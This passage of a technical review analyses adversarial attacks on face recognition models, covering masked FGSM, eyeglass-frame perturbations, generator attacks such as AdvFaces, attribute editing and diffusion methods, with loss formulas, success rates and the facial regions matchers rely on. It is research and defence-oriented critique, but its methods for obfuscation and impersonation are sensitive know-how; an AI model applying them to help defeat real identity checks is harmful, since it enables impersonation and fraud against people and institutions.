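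| ε (brightness from 0 to 1) | Whole-image FGSM | FGSM in the outline | Iterative FGSM in the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97.45% | 97.45% | 97.45% |
| 0.01 | 94.04% | 95.41% | 91.33% |
| 0.05 | 51.12% | 91.33% | 75.15% |
| 0.10 | 20.01% | 56.07% | 44.90% |
| 0.30 | 7.32% | 20.43% | 18.30% |

Confining the perturbation to the area inside the outline weakened FGSM at every budget. The confined attack needed ε = 0.30 to reduce accuracy to about 20%, while the whole-image attack needed only 0.10. Reducing accuracy to between 50% and 60% took ε = 0.10 inside the outline and 0.05 over the whole image. Using ten steps restored some of the confined attack's strength, most clearly at ε = 0.05.

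The counts of changed pixels also allow a rough comparison in L2. Whole-image FGSM changed 50,175 pixels, one fewer than a 224-by-224 image contains. FGSM in the outline changed 20,982, or about 42%, covering a large part of the face well beyond the eyes, nose and mouth. Ignoring the limits on brightness, changing 42% of the pixels gives about 1.3 times the L2 norm of the whole-image attack if ε is doubled, and 1.9 times if it is tripled. The region attack was therefore probably larger in L2 at similar accuracy.

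By the first-order formula, a budget two to three times as large means that the outlined area contained between a third and a half of the gradient mass, about what its share of the pixels would predict. The formula is less reliable for changes this large, but the result gives no sign that this network relied mainly on the outlined area. It was a closed-set network, so it may also have used hair, clothing or backgrounds that recurred in each person's photographs. An open-set matcher could behave differently. Wang does not give the number of attacked images, so readers cannot judge the uncertainty in the percentages.

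The visual comparison in the same study is much less informative because the two attacks had different perturbation budgets. SSIM was 0.36 for whole-image FGSM and 0.99 for FGSM in the outline, but the total change per altered pixel was 37.5 in the whole-image attack and 5.1 in the region attack. If these figures add up grey levels over three colours, they correspond to an ε of about 0.05 and 0.007. Even at ε = 0.01, FGSM in the outline lowered accuracy by only two percentage points, so the attack that left the images nearly unchanged was probably too weak to fool the network often.

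Wang also computed a single perturbation for many faces, again focused on their landmarks. At ε = 0.30 it left accuracy at 46.29%, so it was much weaker than an attack made for each image. It changed 40,147 pixels, almost twice as many as the outline on one face, perhaps because the outlines of different faces don't line up.

Lang and colleagues attacked face matchers through the eye region. Their method accumulates gradients with momentum but does not take their sign, so pixels with larger gradients change more. The loss combines the cosine similarity between embeddings with two penalties, one on the L2 norm of the masked perturbation and one on differences between neighbouring pixels. Both penalties weaken as the attack proceeds. For obfuscation, the loss compares the altered image with the original, so the attack must start from a non-zero perturbation to avoid a zero gradient.

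The test used 500 same-person pairs for obfuscation and 500 different-person pairs for impersonation, all from LFW, with thresholds set for a FAR of about 1%. Lang and colleagues report that the attack had high white-box success but was significantly less successful against models with a different network structure and training data. They also found that impersonation needed much smaller perturbations than obfuscation. The lenient threshold may have contributed to this, as in Mahmoudifar's test.

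SSIM was above 0.98 for all the models, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as the average squared change falls, was above 40 decibels. A PSNR of 40 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 2.55 grey levels over the whole image, or about 6 levels within the changed area if all the change lay in 17.8% of the pixels. A local attack on a face matcher can therefore succeed with small changes, but the study did not measure how large the changes in a whole-face attack would have to be for the same success rate.

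### Eyeglass frames and changes of unlimited size

Attacks with accessory-shaped masks predate both of these studies. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, confined the perturbation to the frames of a pair of glasses, which covered about 6.5% of the face image. Their first attack, a digital one on the whole face, always succeeded with an average change of 1.7 per pixel. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9, so a subtle change spread over the face would be lost when it was printed and photographed. Glasses frames could carry large changes without looking unusual.

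The digital tests covered three closed-set classifiers that recognized 10, 143 and 2,622 people. Sharif and colleagues chose 10 people as attackers for the smallest classifier and 20 for each of the others, with three images per person. Obfuscation through the frames succeeded every time. Impersonation also succeeded every time against the two smaller classifiers, and in 55 of 60 attempts (91.67%) against the largest.

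Three people, all coauthors of the paper, wore the frames in front of a camera in a room without outside windows. Obfuscation succeeded in 80% to 100% of their images, although one wearer needed larger frames to fool one of the classifiers. Impersonation succeeded in 16% to 100% of images across six combinations of wearer and target. When Sharif and colleagues also required the classifier to reach a minimum confidence, the success rate fell to zero for two of the six combinations and stayed at 100% for two others. The results show that such attacks were possible, but there were too few wearers and targets to estimate a general success rate.

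The same group returned to eyeglasses in *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018). According to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026), other researchers moved on to stickers on hats, eye make-up and fabric face masks. The survey says they turned to larger patches and stickers because eyeglass frames have a small area. It adds that anti-spoofing defences can detect flat accessories, which also work less well against commercial systems.

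The eye-region and eyeglass attacks both change a small part of the face, but their perturbations differ greatly in size. In a 224-by-224 colour image, frames covering 6.5% of the pixels contain about 9,800 values. Changing each by 100 grey levels, an illustrative figure, gives an L2 norm of 39. The eye-region attack has a PSNR of at least 40, which corresponds to an L2 norm below 2 on a 112-by-112 crop. After adjusting for image size, the eyeglass perturbation is about ten times as large.

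The choice of defence depends on how much the attacker can change each pixel. When the changes are small, training on images with small perturbations or removing fine noise may be enough. When the attacker can set the pixels in a region to any value, little of the original information there survives, so the defender has reason to find the region and ignore it, or to train the matcher to cope without it. Ignoring a region also discards whatever it reveals about identity, which is a greater loss around the eyes than on the rim of a pair of glasses. A defence that works against one shape may also fail against another. Tong and colleagues found that training with adversarial rectangles on the face, which helps against eyeglass frames, failed against face masks.

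## Trained generators that concentrate changes on salient features

AdvFaces uses a trained neural network, the generator, to output the whole perturbation. The generator can alter any pixel, unlike a masked attack, which changes only the regions the attacker has selected. The evidence from Deb and colleagues suggests that the largest changes tend to fall on salient regions of the face, such as the eyebrows and nose. It does not support their stronger claim that the generator alters only those regions.

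### How AdvFaces works

Training uses three networks. The generator *G* takes a face photograph x and outputs a perturbation G(x) of the same size. Adding G(x) to the photograph gives the attacked image. Deb and colleagues call G(x) an "adversarial mask", though it is not a grid of ones and zeros like the masks in region attacks. A face matcher, here FaceNet, compares the attacked image with a reference photograph. The third network, the discriminator *D*, learns to tell attacked images from untouched ones, which pushes the generator towards changes that look natural. The generator and discriminator are trained against each other and together form a generative adversarial network (GAN).

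The identity loss depends on the attacker's goal. Let F(a, b) be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two images, and y a photograph of the person to be impersonated:

$$L_{\text{identity}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[F(x,\, x+G(x))\big] \quad \text{(obfuscation)}$$

$$L_{\text{identity}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[1 - F(y,\, x+G(x))\big] \quad \text{(impersonation)}$$

𝔼 is the average over the training photographs. Lowering the first loss moves the attacked image away from the original probe, and lowering the second moves it towards the target. The algorithm box in the appendix swaps the two formulas, apparently by mistake.

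A perturbation loss penalizes large changes, and a GAN loss penalizes unnatural ones:

$$L_{\text{perturbation}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(\varepsilon,\, \|G(x)\|_2)\big]$$

$$L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log(1 - D(x+G(x)))\big]$$

D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is untouched. The discriminator adjusts its weights to raise the GAN loss, while the generator adjusts its own to lower it. Because the discriminator judges the image in patches, an artefact in one place counts even if the rest looks normal. The full objective is:

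$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + 10\,L_{\text{identity}} + L_{\text{perturbation}}$$

With these weights, and ignoring the GAN loss, increasing the norm by 1 above ε is worthwhile only if it improves the similarity by more than 0.1.

Deb and colleagues trained two generators on CASIA-WebFace, a set of 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people. One was for obfuscation, with ε = 3, and the other was for impersonation, with ε = 8. The impersonation generator also takes a single photograph of the target as input. Training took 200,000 steps of 32 photographs each, or about 13 passes through the set. A trained generator produces an attacked image in one forward pass, which takes about 0.01 seconds on a graphics card.

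The ε in the perturbation loss prevents the generator from learning to output no perturbation. The obfuscation loss compares the probe with an altered copy of itself, so its gradient starts at zero, as described earlier. Suppose a perturbation with norm *d* lowers the similarity to 1 − 0.05d². As the norm grows, the weighted identity loss then falls at a rate of *d*, while a plain norm penalty rises at a rate of 1. Below d = 1, the penalty rises faster than the identity loss falls, so the perturbation shrinks to nothing. With max(ε, d), the penalty is constant up to ε and doesn't discourage growth in that range. Deb and colleagues report that without this constraint the generator outputs an empty mask.

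They call ε the minimum size of the perturbation, but the formula doesn't enforce a minimum, because a perturbation of zero has the same perturbation loss as one with a norm of exactly ε.

### How concentrated the changes are

Deb and colleagues say the perturbation loss restricts the changes to salient pixels. But this loss depends only on the L2 norm, which does not depend on where the changes are and can be the same for a few large changes as for many small ones.

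The losses together can still favour concentrated changes. Under an L2 penalty, the most efficient way to move an embedding is to change each value roughly in proportion to its gradient, as in the L2 gradient step. If FaceNet's gradients are largest around the eyes and nose, the losses favour the largest changes there and smaller changes wherever else the gradient isn't zero.

Limiting the size of a perturbation does not by itself concentrate it in the middle of the image. *AdvFaceGAN* (Huang et al., 2025) describes an earlier generator for attacking image classifiers that also adds a norm-limited perturbation, but its changes are most apparent at the edges and corners of the image.

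The main evidence for localization is a picture of the altered pixels on example faces. Deb and colleagues showed only pixels whose perturbation exceeded 0.40 in magnitude, and these lay on the eyebrows, eyeballs and nose. In the appendix, they add the generator's output to an image with brightness from 0 to 1. On that scale, 0.40 is 102 of the 255 grey levels, so the picture would omit a change of 100 levels.

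The norm limits how many values can pass such a threshold. Assume that the perturbation's L2 norm is close to ε = 3, and that the norm and the threshold of 0.40 use the same scale. If *N* values exceed the threshold, then:

$$N \times 0.40^2 \le 3^2, \qquad N \le 56$$

That is 0.07% of the 76,800 values in a 160-by-160 colour image. Even if each belonged to a different pixel, 56 seem too few to trace the eyebrows, eyeballs and nose, so one of the assumptions may be wrong. Deb and colleagues may have rescaled the perturbation before applying the threshold, or the norm may have been well above 3.

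Other measurements leave the norm uncertain. Huang et al. used the same form of perturbation loss in their own generator, and the average norm settled at 4.00 for ε = 4 and 5.01 for ε = 5, which makes the first assumption plausible. However, an example in the AdvFaces appendix has a mean squared error of 40.82, which implies a norm of about 6.9 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Deb and colleagues do not say whether this example is an obfuscation or an impersonation attack. With a norm of 6.9, up to about 300 values could exceed 0.40, but that is only 0.4% of the image.

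The values below the threshold could matter too. Suppose the total norm is 3 and 20 values change by 0.45. Each of the other 76,780 values could then change by about 2 grey levels. The thresholded picture would show only 20 dots, although the attack had altered the whole photograph. Mahmoudifar's white-box test showed that changes this small can be effective.

"Concentrated" therefore means that the strongest changes in the example faces fall on particular features. Other pixels can change too, and those features may not account for most of the total change. To show that they do, Deb and colleagues would have needed to report each region's share of the squared perturbation alongside its share of the image area. They could also have removed every change below 0.40 and checked whether the attack still worked. When they tested the method without individual losses, they examined image quality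 and evasion but not where the changes fell.

Huang et al. classify AdvFaces as a global attack and reserve "local" for attacks that use items such as glasses, hats and eye make-up. Their label fits what the generator is allowed to change, while Deb and colleagues describe where it makes its strongest changes.

### Editing an attribute

A generator can also make changes to a face that people could describe in words, such as adding glasses or making the hair blond. *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) does this with an image editor called StarGAN. StarGAN's encoder turns a photograph and a list of attributes into a feature map, a grid of numbers that describes the image, and its decoder turns the feature map back into a picture.

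The attack encodes the photograph once with its original attributes *c* and once with a single attribute changed, *c′*. It then blends the two feature maps:

$$f^* = \beta \odot \mathrm{Enc}(x,c) + (1-\beta)\odot \mathrm{Enc}(x,c')$$

The blend β has a separate value between 0 and 1 for every position and channel of the map. If the original feature is 2 and the edited one is 6, β = 0.25 gives 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6 = 5. The attacker adjusts β over up to 500 steps to bring the decoded image's embedding within the match threshold of the target's. A smoothness penalty discourages large differences between neighbouring values of β. StarGAN needs training only once, but each attack requires a new search for β, whereas AdvFaces generates each attack in a single pass.

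Qiu and colleagues attacked four ResNet matchers with photographs of 1,280 people, using 17 attributes for each. At a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, impersonation succeeded in 99% to almost 100% of cases on average across the attributes. With the edits alone, without the optimized blend, at most 0.31% of photographs matched the target, even when a match with any one of the 17 edits counted as a success. Using one blending number for the whole attribute was no better. The attack works because it can adjust the features separately at each position, and the visible edit mainly makes those adjustments look plausible.

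Qiu and colleagues show difference images in which SemanticAdv's changes follow the edited attribute, while those of a pixel-based attack spread evenly. Some attributes, such as a slightly open mouth or arched eyebrows, are local, but pale skin covers the whole face, and hair colour mostly affects pixels outside the eyes, nose and mouth. Only some of SemanticAdv's edits can therefore be described as attacks on those three features.

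Even an edit to the mouth can change pixels elsewhere, because the decoder redraws the entire picture and does not reproduce an unedited photograph exactly. Qiu and colleagues add a step that reduces this error, but the method does not force distant pixels to keep their original values. The smoothness penalty limits how abruptly β varies but does not restrict where it varies.

At a stricter threshold, a FAR of 0.01%, the most local edits, to mouth opening and eyebrow shape, succeeded in fewer than half of cases, while pale skin and eyeglasses lost less of their effect. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the matchers are more robust to changes in local shape than in colour. A simpler possibility is that editing a larger area gives the search more features to adjust. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because the attributes differ in both kind and area.

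Khedr, Xiong and He (2023), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes*, later chose the attribute separately for each photograph. They changed each of 40 attributes in turn, measured the similarity between the original and edited embeddings, and started the attack from the attribute that lowered it most. This ranking favours attributes with a large effect on the matcher, whether the edit is local or covers the whole face. It measures how far the embedding moves, but not whether it moves towards the person to be impersonated.

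In impersonation attacks computed on FaceNet, the method succeeded against nine other matchers in 42.6% of cases on average, compared with 23.1% for SemanticAdv. The methods also combine features differently, so the choice of attribute may not explain the whole gap. A second experiment compared ranked attributes with random ones in otherwise similar attacks that used only the target's scores, which better isolated the effect of that choice. Ranking raised average impersonation success by 13 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model. Editing two attributes instead of one lowered the average transfer success in the FaceNet test to 40.7%.

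### Generators from 2025 and 2026

AdvFaceGAN kept the AdvFaces approach of adding a generated perturbation, but trained the generator against several matchers and penalized low SSIM. Its identity loss rewards similarity to both the original person and the target, so that one image can match either. None of the losses specifies a facial region.

The SSIM penalty can still affect where the changes go. Random noise with a standard deviation of 3 grey levels lowers the contrast-and-pattern part of SSIM to about 0.92 in a smooth patch with a standard deviation of 5, but only to about 0.995 in a textured patch with a standard deviation of 30. Penalizing low SSIM may therefore push changes into eyebrows and hair, where texture hides them, even if those areas have little effect on the matcher.

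The choice of training matchers had a large effect on the attack's success, without any increase in the visible area. When Huang et al. trained with FaceNet alone, 69.5% of impersonations succeeded against MobileFace, which was not used in training. Adding three networks trained with other loss functions raised this to 91.4%, while the perturbation's norm rose only from 4.49 to 4.55. A generator's success against models not used in its training is therefore not good evidence that it has found the right facial region.

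Other recent attacks use diffusion models, which generate pictures by learning to remove noise. Many of these models work on a latent, a compressed grid of numbers that a decoder can turn back into an image. Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *DiffAttack*, encode the original photograph as a latent *z*, add a known amount of noise *n*, and have the model predict that noise as n̂. Subtracting the prediction gives a reconstructed latent, ẑ. If *a* is the share of the original signal's variance that remains after adding noise, the reconstruction error is:

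$$\hat z - z = \sqrt{\frac{1-a}{a}}\,(n-\hat n)$$

A perfect prediction would return the original latent, so DiffAttack tunes the model to make errors that change the person's apparent identity. It keeps the main network fixed and trains low-rank adapters, small matrices added to its attention layers, for 45 steps on each pair of people. Three matchers are used in training, and the attack is tested on a fourth that was not. The losses move the altered face's embedding towards the target person's, favour movement along the line from the original embedding to the target's, and penalize remaining similarity to the original.

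The reported impersonation success rate averages 84.86% across four matchers and two photograph collections of 1,000 pairs each. The rate was 62.63% against FaceNet and between 87.72% and 95.03% against the other three. The tests used a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 1%, ten times as high as in the AdvFaces tests. Without an attack, 4.31% of the images matched the target.

Each of DiffAttack's eight success rates equals, to two decimal places, 0.98785 times the corresponding rate for Adv-TGD, the same researchers' masked attack. For example, 88.80% becomes 87.72%. A single test on 1,000 pairs could not produce 87.72%, because its results would come in steps of 0.1 percentage points. The DiffAttack paper explains neither point, so the 84.86% average is weak evidence of how well the method works.

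DiffAttack is a global attack because it can change any part of the image. It uses no mask, and an adapter isn't tied to one region, so tuning it to alter a nose can also affect how the model redraws the background. The face probably changes most, because face matchers guide the attack, but the paper has no difference map to confirm this. The reported PSNR of 24.54 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 15 grey levels, but it doesn't show whether the changes are spread widely or concentrated in a few places.

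Ahmadieh and Karimian argue that leaving out the mask avoids visible halos around the edited area, though they give no measurements of halos. Adv-TGD takes the opposite approach and restores the original latent outside a soft facial mask:

$$\hat z_{\text{blend}} = M \odot \hat z + (1-M)\odot z$$

Each latent cell corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels, so this border is coarser than one drawn on the image. Using frequency analysis, Ahmadieh and Karimian found that most of the change was in broad structure and shading rather than fine pixel noise. A region attack can therefore alter the shape of a face without leaving grainy patterns like those of FGSM.

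Masking strengthened the attack with two of the three image generators they tested. The combined landmark-and-saliency mask beat full-image editing with Stable Diffusion 2.1, as described earlier, and with version 1.5 (87.5% to 84.0%). With FLUX.1, which has a different architecture, full-image editing did slightly better (84.0% to 83.5%). The mask raised PSNR by 2.3 to 4.6 decibels with all three generators, so its more consistent benefit was preserving the original photograph.

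## Which parts of the face recognition models depend on

Region attacks usually target the eyes, nose and mouth, on the assumption that face recognition models depend on them most. Measurements support targeting more of the face. The middle of the face matters most on average, especially the nose and eyes, but much of the useful information is in the eyebrows, forehead and ordinary skin. The ranking of individual features also depends on how researchers measure importance.

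### Three kinds of measurement

To find which parts of the face a model depends on, researchers can compute a saliency map from gradients, cover part of the face and record how far the similarity score drops, or attack one part at a time and count the successes. These methods can give different results even for the same model.

Covering a region of the face and measuring how far the similarity score drops can understate what an attack on that region could do. Suppose a score of 0.60 is the sum of 0.25 from the eyes, 0.10 from the mouth and 0.25 from the rest of the face, and the match threshold is 0.40. Covering the mouth lowers the score to 0.50, which is still a match. An attacker who changes the pixels of the mouth may be able to make its contribution negative. If it becomes −0.15, the score falls to 0.35 and the matcher rejects the pair. A covering test can also miss important regions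 when they carry the same information. If either the eyes or the eyebrows are enough to identify somebody, covering only one of them hardly lowers the score.

Gradient maps have a different weakness. A popular method, Grad-CAM, computes importance on one of the network's last feature maps, often a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and stretches the result over the photograph. In a 112-by-112 image, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. This assumes that a cell responds only to the pixels beneath it. Zhang and Günther (2026) tested this in *FAME* by altering a face photograph until a chosen cell's activations approached zero and recording which pixels had changed. These pixels lay roughly beneath the cell in a shallower network, but in two deeper ones, cells at the top of the grid responded to the centre of the face. A stretched map could therefore highlight the forehead when the network was responding to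 the nose.

Their own method turns an attack into a saliency map. It lowers the similarity between two photographs in 500 small steps, takes the absolute change at each pixel and blurs the result. Light blurring leaves scattered dots around the nose and mouth, while heavy blurring highlights almost the whole face. The map also depends on the pair of photographs. It highlighted the eyes and forehead for a person whose mouth was covered, and the bridge of the nose and the outline of the cheek for a frontal photograph paired with a profile.

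To check such maps, Zhang and Günther removed the highest-ranked pixels from the probe in steps of 10% and measured the matcher's accuracy at its original threshold. A better map should make accuracy fall faster. With the same deep network, accuracy on frontal and profile pairs, averaged over all the steps, was 55.8% with their method and 74.9% with Grad-CAM. This is also a covering test, so its result depends on what replaces the removed pixels. Black squares add sharp edges that the network may respond to, while blurring may leave enough information for recognition.

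### Moving one feature at a time

Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces*, made an early comparison of attacks on separate features. Their attack moves facial landmarks instead of changing brightness. It starts from the positions *P* of 68 landmarks and looks for a displacement *f* for each. A smooth warp then carries the landmarks to their new positions and shifts the surrounding pixels with them. The update applies FGSM's rule to coordinates:

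$$f^{(t+1)} = f^{(t)} + \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{P+f^{(t)}} L\right)$$

The loss *L* is a term that rises as the classifier's probability for the right person falls, minus a penalty on the landmarks' average squared displacement. Because this simple method moves each landmark separately, it can distort the face. A grouped version replaces the separate movements within each feature with the shift and the horizontal and vertical stretch that fit them best. A nose can then move or widen but keeps its general shape. The grouped version has no displacement penalty, so features can move further.

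The white-box test used a FaceNet network trained as a classifier. The percentages show how often the attack made it name the wrong person:

| Region moved | Landmarks | Simple method | Grouped method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyebrows | 10 | 61.92% | 79.45% |
| Eyes | 12 | 55.59% | 83.06% |
| Nose | 9 | 82.50% | 89.37% |
| Mouth | 20 | 49.27% | 77.13% |
| Jaw | 17 | 12.54% | 49.26% |
| All five | 68 | 99.86% | 99.96% |

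Attacks on the nose succeeded most often under both methods, although the nose has the fewest landmarks, so the number of movable points does not explain the ranking. The other results depend more on the method. Attacks on the eyebrows succeeded more often than attacks on the eyes under the simple method, but less often under the grouped one. Success for the jaw was almost four times as high under the grouped method, so a region can look unimportant because the attack allows too little movement there. The grouped attack needed an average of 37.6 steps for the jaw, compared with 10.7 for the nose.

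These figures describe a closed-set classifier, so they may not carry over to an open-set matcher.

Moving landmarks also differs from changing pixel values directly. Suppose a dark eyebrow with a brightness of 60 borders skin with a brightness of 180. Moving the border by one pixel changes the values along it by 120 grey levels, while the same movement on an evenly lit cheek changes almost nothing. Warping therefore acts mainly on edges and shapes, whereas a pixel attack can add a faint pattern to smooth skin without changing any shapes. This may help explain why landmark warping kept much of its success against classifiers trained to resist pixel attacks.

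The 82.50% for the nose therefore shows that the classifier was sensitive to the nose's shape and position, but FGSM confined to the nose could be more or less effective. The table doesn't cover the forehead or the inner cheeks, where none of the 68 landmarks lie. A system that realigned the warped photograph might also undo part of the movement.

### Covering a region and using it alone

Tests that cover parts of the face tend to show that models depend most on the eyes. *End2End Occluded Face Recognition by Masking Corrupted Features* (2021) compared several recognition methods on faces with different parts hidden. Covering the eyes lowered accuracy considerably for all of them, while covering the mouth had little effect. The paper also ranks the nose below the eyes in importance, unlike the landmark attacks.

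*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* measured how much each facial region helps to tell people apart. It hid the same region in both photographs of 1,000 pairs of different people, then compared the photographs with one matcher, MobileFace. Hiding the eyes or nose raised the similarity most, and hiding the mouth or cheeks raised it less. Part of the increase may come from the identical blank shape in both photographs.

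*An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained Face Verification* (2018) found that the forehead matters too. Performance fell by a large margin when the forehead was hidden in at least one of the two images being compared, much as it did when the mouth and nose were hidden. The images were everyday photographs, so other differences between them, such as pose, could account for some of the loss.

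Ozturk and colleagues turned the covering test around. Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, trained separate networks that received only one patch of the face. Each patch in this table covers a quarter of the image. The Hadrian test set contains pairs in which beards and moustaches vary:

| Input | Average accuracy on seven test sets | Accuracy on Hadrian |
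|---|---|---|
| Upper middle | 92.32% | 93.72% |
| Centre | 94.41% | 94.45% |
| Lower middle | 93.28% | 88.17% |
| Upper corner | 90.15% | 89.50% |
| Whole face | 95.09% | 93.70% |

With the usual alignment, the central patch contains the eyes and nose but not the mouth. The upper patch contains the forehead, eyebrows and eyes, and the lower patch contains most of the nose, the mouth and the chin. Models can recognize faces accurately from any one of these patches, so no single feature is indispensable. On Hadrian, the upper patch gave the same accuracy as the whole face and the central patch gave slightly higher accuracy, probably because both patches left out most of the facial hair.

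The advantage of central patches was larger when the patches were much smaller. With patches one sixteenth the size of the image, accuracy averaged 89.08% at the best position and 61.34% at an upper corner, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing on balanced pairs.

These results measure how much identity information a region contains. A matcher trained on whole faces may use only some of that information, because it can rely on whichever features were easiest to learn.

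### Differences between models

Li and Shao argue that no fixed list of facial features suits every face recognition model. They computed the gradient of the similarity score at a middle layer of several networks and enlarged each result to cover the face. The highlighted features differed between networks, and they also changed within the same network as the momentum FGSM attack altered the photograph.

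Their Attention-aggregated Attack uses this movement. It first runs an ordinary attack and adds up the middle-layer gradients from all its steps, then starts again from the original photograph with the sum as a guide. The sum covers more of the face than any one map, so the attack should also disturb features that matter to other models. It transferred better than momentum FGSM, which fits this explanation, but adding up gradients could also help by making the attack direction more stable.

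The direct evidence that models differ consists of example pictures, with no measurements over many faces. The maps also have the stretching problem that Zhang and Günther found, although it should be milder in middle layers, where each cell usually depends on a smaller area of the image.

Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025), in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, made a much larger comparison, with 1,000 people, 10 to 20 photographs of each, and nine pretrained matchers. To highlight pixels, they took pairs of photographs of the same person and multiplied the activations in nine early layers by the positive gradients of a similarity loss. A segmentation network then assigned the highlighted pixels to 19 classes, such as nose, left eye, hair and background.

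With all nine layers combined, the matchers relied on broadly similar regions. Depending on the matcher, the nose contained 18.6% to 29.7% of the top 1% of pixels, and the nose, eyes and mouth together contained 25% to 34%. General facial skin, including the cheeks and forehead, contained about half.

Skin covers far more of the face than the nose does, so these shares do not mean that a typical skin pixel matters more. In one ArcFace network, the nose was overrepresented among the most strongly activated pixels, with 10.8% of all positively activated pixels but 20.5% of the top 1%. Skin's share fell from 58.3% to 55.0%.

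Individual layers varied more, with the share of skin in the first layer of six related networks ranging from 35% to 67%. This may explain why the two studies' results differ, because Li and Shao compared one layer from each network, and combining nine layers can partly cancel out the differences between them.

### Differences between people

Borsukiewicz and colleagues also propose that each person has a characteristic pattern of important pixels. They scaled each map to add up to 1 and measured the overlap between two maps, P and Q, with the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

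$$BC(P,Q)=\sum_x\sqrt{P(x)\,Q(x)}$$

The overlap score ranges from 0 for maps with no pixels in common to 1 for identical maps. The average was 0.20 to 0.57 for photographs of the same person and 0.04 to 0.13 for photographs of different people, depending on the layer and network.

Alignment may explain part of this gap. The described procedure aligns each person's photographs with a reference photograph of that person, but no alignment across people is described. The coefficient is very sensitive to position. Two maps that each highlight a single pixel score 1 if the pixels coincide and 0 if they are neighbours. Two people's maps could therefore both highlight the nose and still overlap little because the noses are in different places in the image.

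The share of top pixels on the nose also varies considerably between photographs of the same person. For one person examined in detail, it averaged 17.6% but ranged from 4.3% to 44.0%. The averages for ten people ranged only from 17.6% to 25.1%, though averages naturally vary less than single photographs. The wide range within one person's photographs shows that a person's average map can fit a new photograph badly.

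A covering test supports the maps more directly. Borsukiewicz and colleagues blackened the pixels ranked highest in one matcher's map and measured the similarity with all nine matchers. Blackening the top 1% of pixels lowered the score by 0.115 on average, about a quarter of the uncovered average of 0.46 for women and 0.48 for men. Blackening 1% of the pixels at random lowered it by 0.029. With 10% of the pixels blackened, the losses were 0.337 for the highest-ranked pixels and 0.167 for random ones.

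The maps therefore identify pixels that are important to other matchers too. But random positions are a weak comparison for the claim about individuals, because they include background and hair. Using another person's map, aligned to the same face, would have tested whether a personal map works better than generally targeting the middle of the face.

### Unknown models and partial defences

The middle of the face is the most reliable general choice for a region attack on an unknown model, because networks with different designs depend on it. A narrow mask based on one model's saliency map is riskier because it may leave out pixels that the target model uses.

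An attack on the right region may still fail, because the unknown system can crop and align the photograph differently. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025), attacks succeeded almost every time when the target used the same face detector as the attacker, but success fell by up to 78% when it used a different one. The overlap between the detectors' face boxes explained only about 15% of the variation in how much the attacks weakened, so a shifted crop is probably not the only cause.

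*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) tested the effect of matching the target's input processing when computing an attack. Against matchers that the attacker had not used, this raised the success rate of momentum FGSM with a uniform budget from 24.4% to 74.6%, and that of an attack with a separate budget for each pixel from 86.0% to 98.2%. A region attack that fails on an unknown system may therefore target the right region but use the wrong crop or alignment.

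A defence that protects only the eyes, nose and mouth leaves the eyebrows and skin unprotected. The grouped landmark attack exploited the eyebrows in 79.45% of cases, and the skin held about half of the top pixels in the nine matchers. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports that an attack confined to the forehead also transferred to a model not used to create it.

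Ignoring a suspicious region can also make the matcher depend more on the rest of the face, as the map for the person with a covered mouth suggests. A system could instead use patch networks like those of Ozturk and colleagues to compare several regions separately and look for one whose score differs from the others. Combining the scores of their quarter-image patches gave an average accuracy of 95.18%, about the same as the whole-face network. The researchers tested recognition and explanation but did not attack the patches, so it is unclear whether an attacker could change several regional scores together.

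## Success, transfer and visibility compared

In the main published comparison, AdvFaces transferred better than FGSM and PGD and kept photographs much closer to the originals. Differences in settings explain much of the gap in visibility and may explain part of the gap in transfer. In later experiments, using a different source model or allowing larger perturbations changed success rates by more than 50 percentage points, even though the attacks could still alter every pixel.

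### The 2019 comparison

Deb and colleagues computed AdvFaces, PGD and FGSM attacks on FaceNet. They tested the altered photographs on FaceNet and four other matchers, including two commercial products that they call COTS-A and COTS-B. The obfuscation test used 484,514 same-person pairs from LFW. The percentages are success rates:

| Matcher | Obfuscation: AdvFaces | PGD | FGSM | Impersonation: AdvFaces | PGD | FGSM |
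|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99.67% | 99.70% | 99.96% | 20.85% | 76.79% | 13.04% |
| SphereFace | 97.22% | 99.34% | 98.71% | 20.19% | 9.03% | 2.34% |
| ArcFace | 64.53% | 33.25% | 35.30% | 24.30% | 19.50% | 8.34% |
| COTS-A | 82.98% | 18.74% | 32.48% | 20.75% | 1.76% | 1.40% |
| COTS-B | 60.71% | 1.49% | 18.75% | 19.85% | 12.49% | 4.67% |
| Average SSIM | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

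For obfuscation, all three attacks succeeded almost every time on FaceNet and SphereFace. On the other three matchers, AdvFaces beat the better of the two gradient attacks by 29 to 51 percentage points.

For impersonation, PGD succeeded far more often than AdvFaces on FaceNet, but in at most 19.50% of cases on the other matchers. AdvFaces succeeded in 20% to 24% of cases on every matcher, including those it had not trained on. PGD computes a new perturbation for each photograph and can exploit quirks of the source model, while a generator such as AdvFaces has to learn changes that work on many faces. Deb and colleagues also note that a large perturbation may add facial features of the target person, which other matchers would probably detect too.

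The number of pairs makes the obfuscation results look more precise than they are. LFW has 530 photographs of George W. Bush, which form 530 × 529 = 280,370 ordered pairs. If the test counted ordered pairs, as seems likely from the total, pairs of Bush photographs make up 58% of the test.

### How settings affect the visible gap

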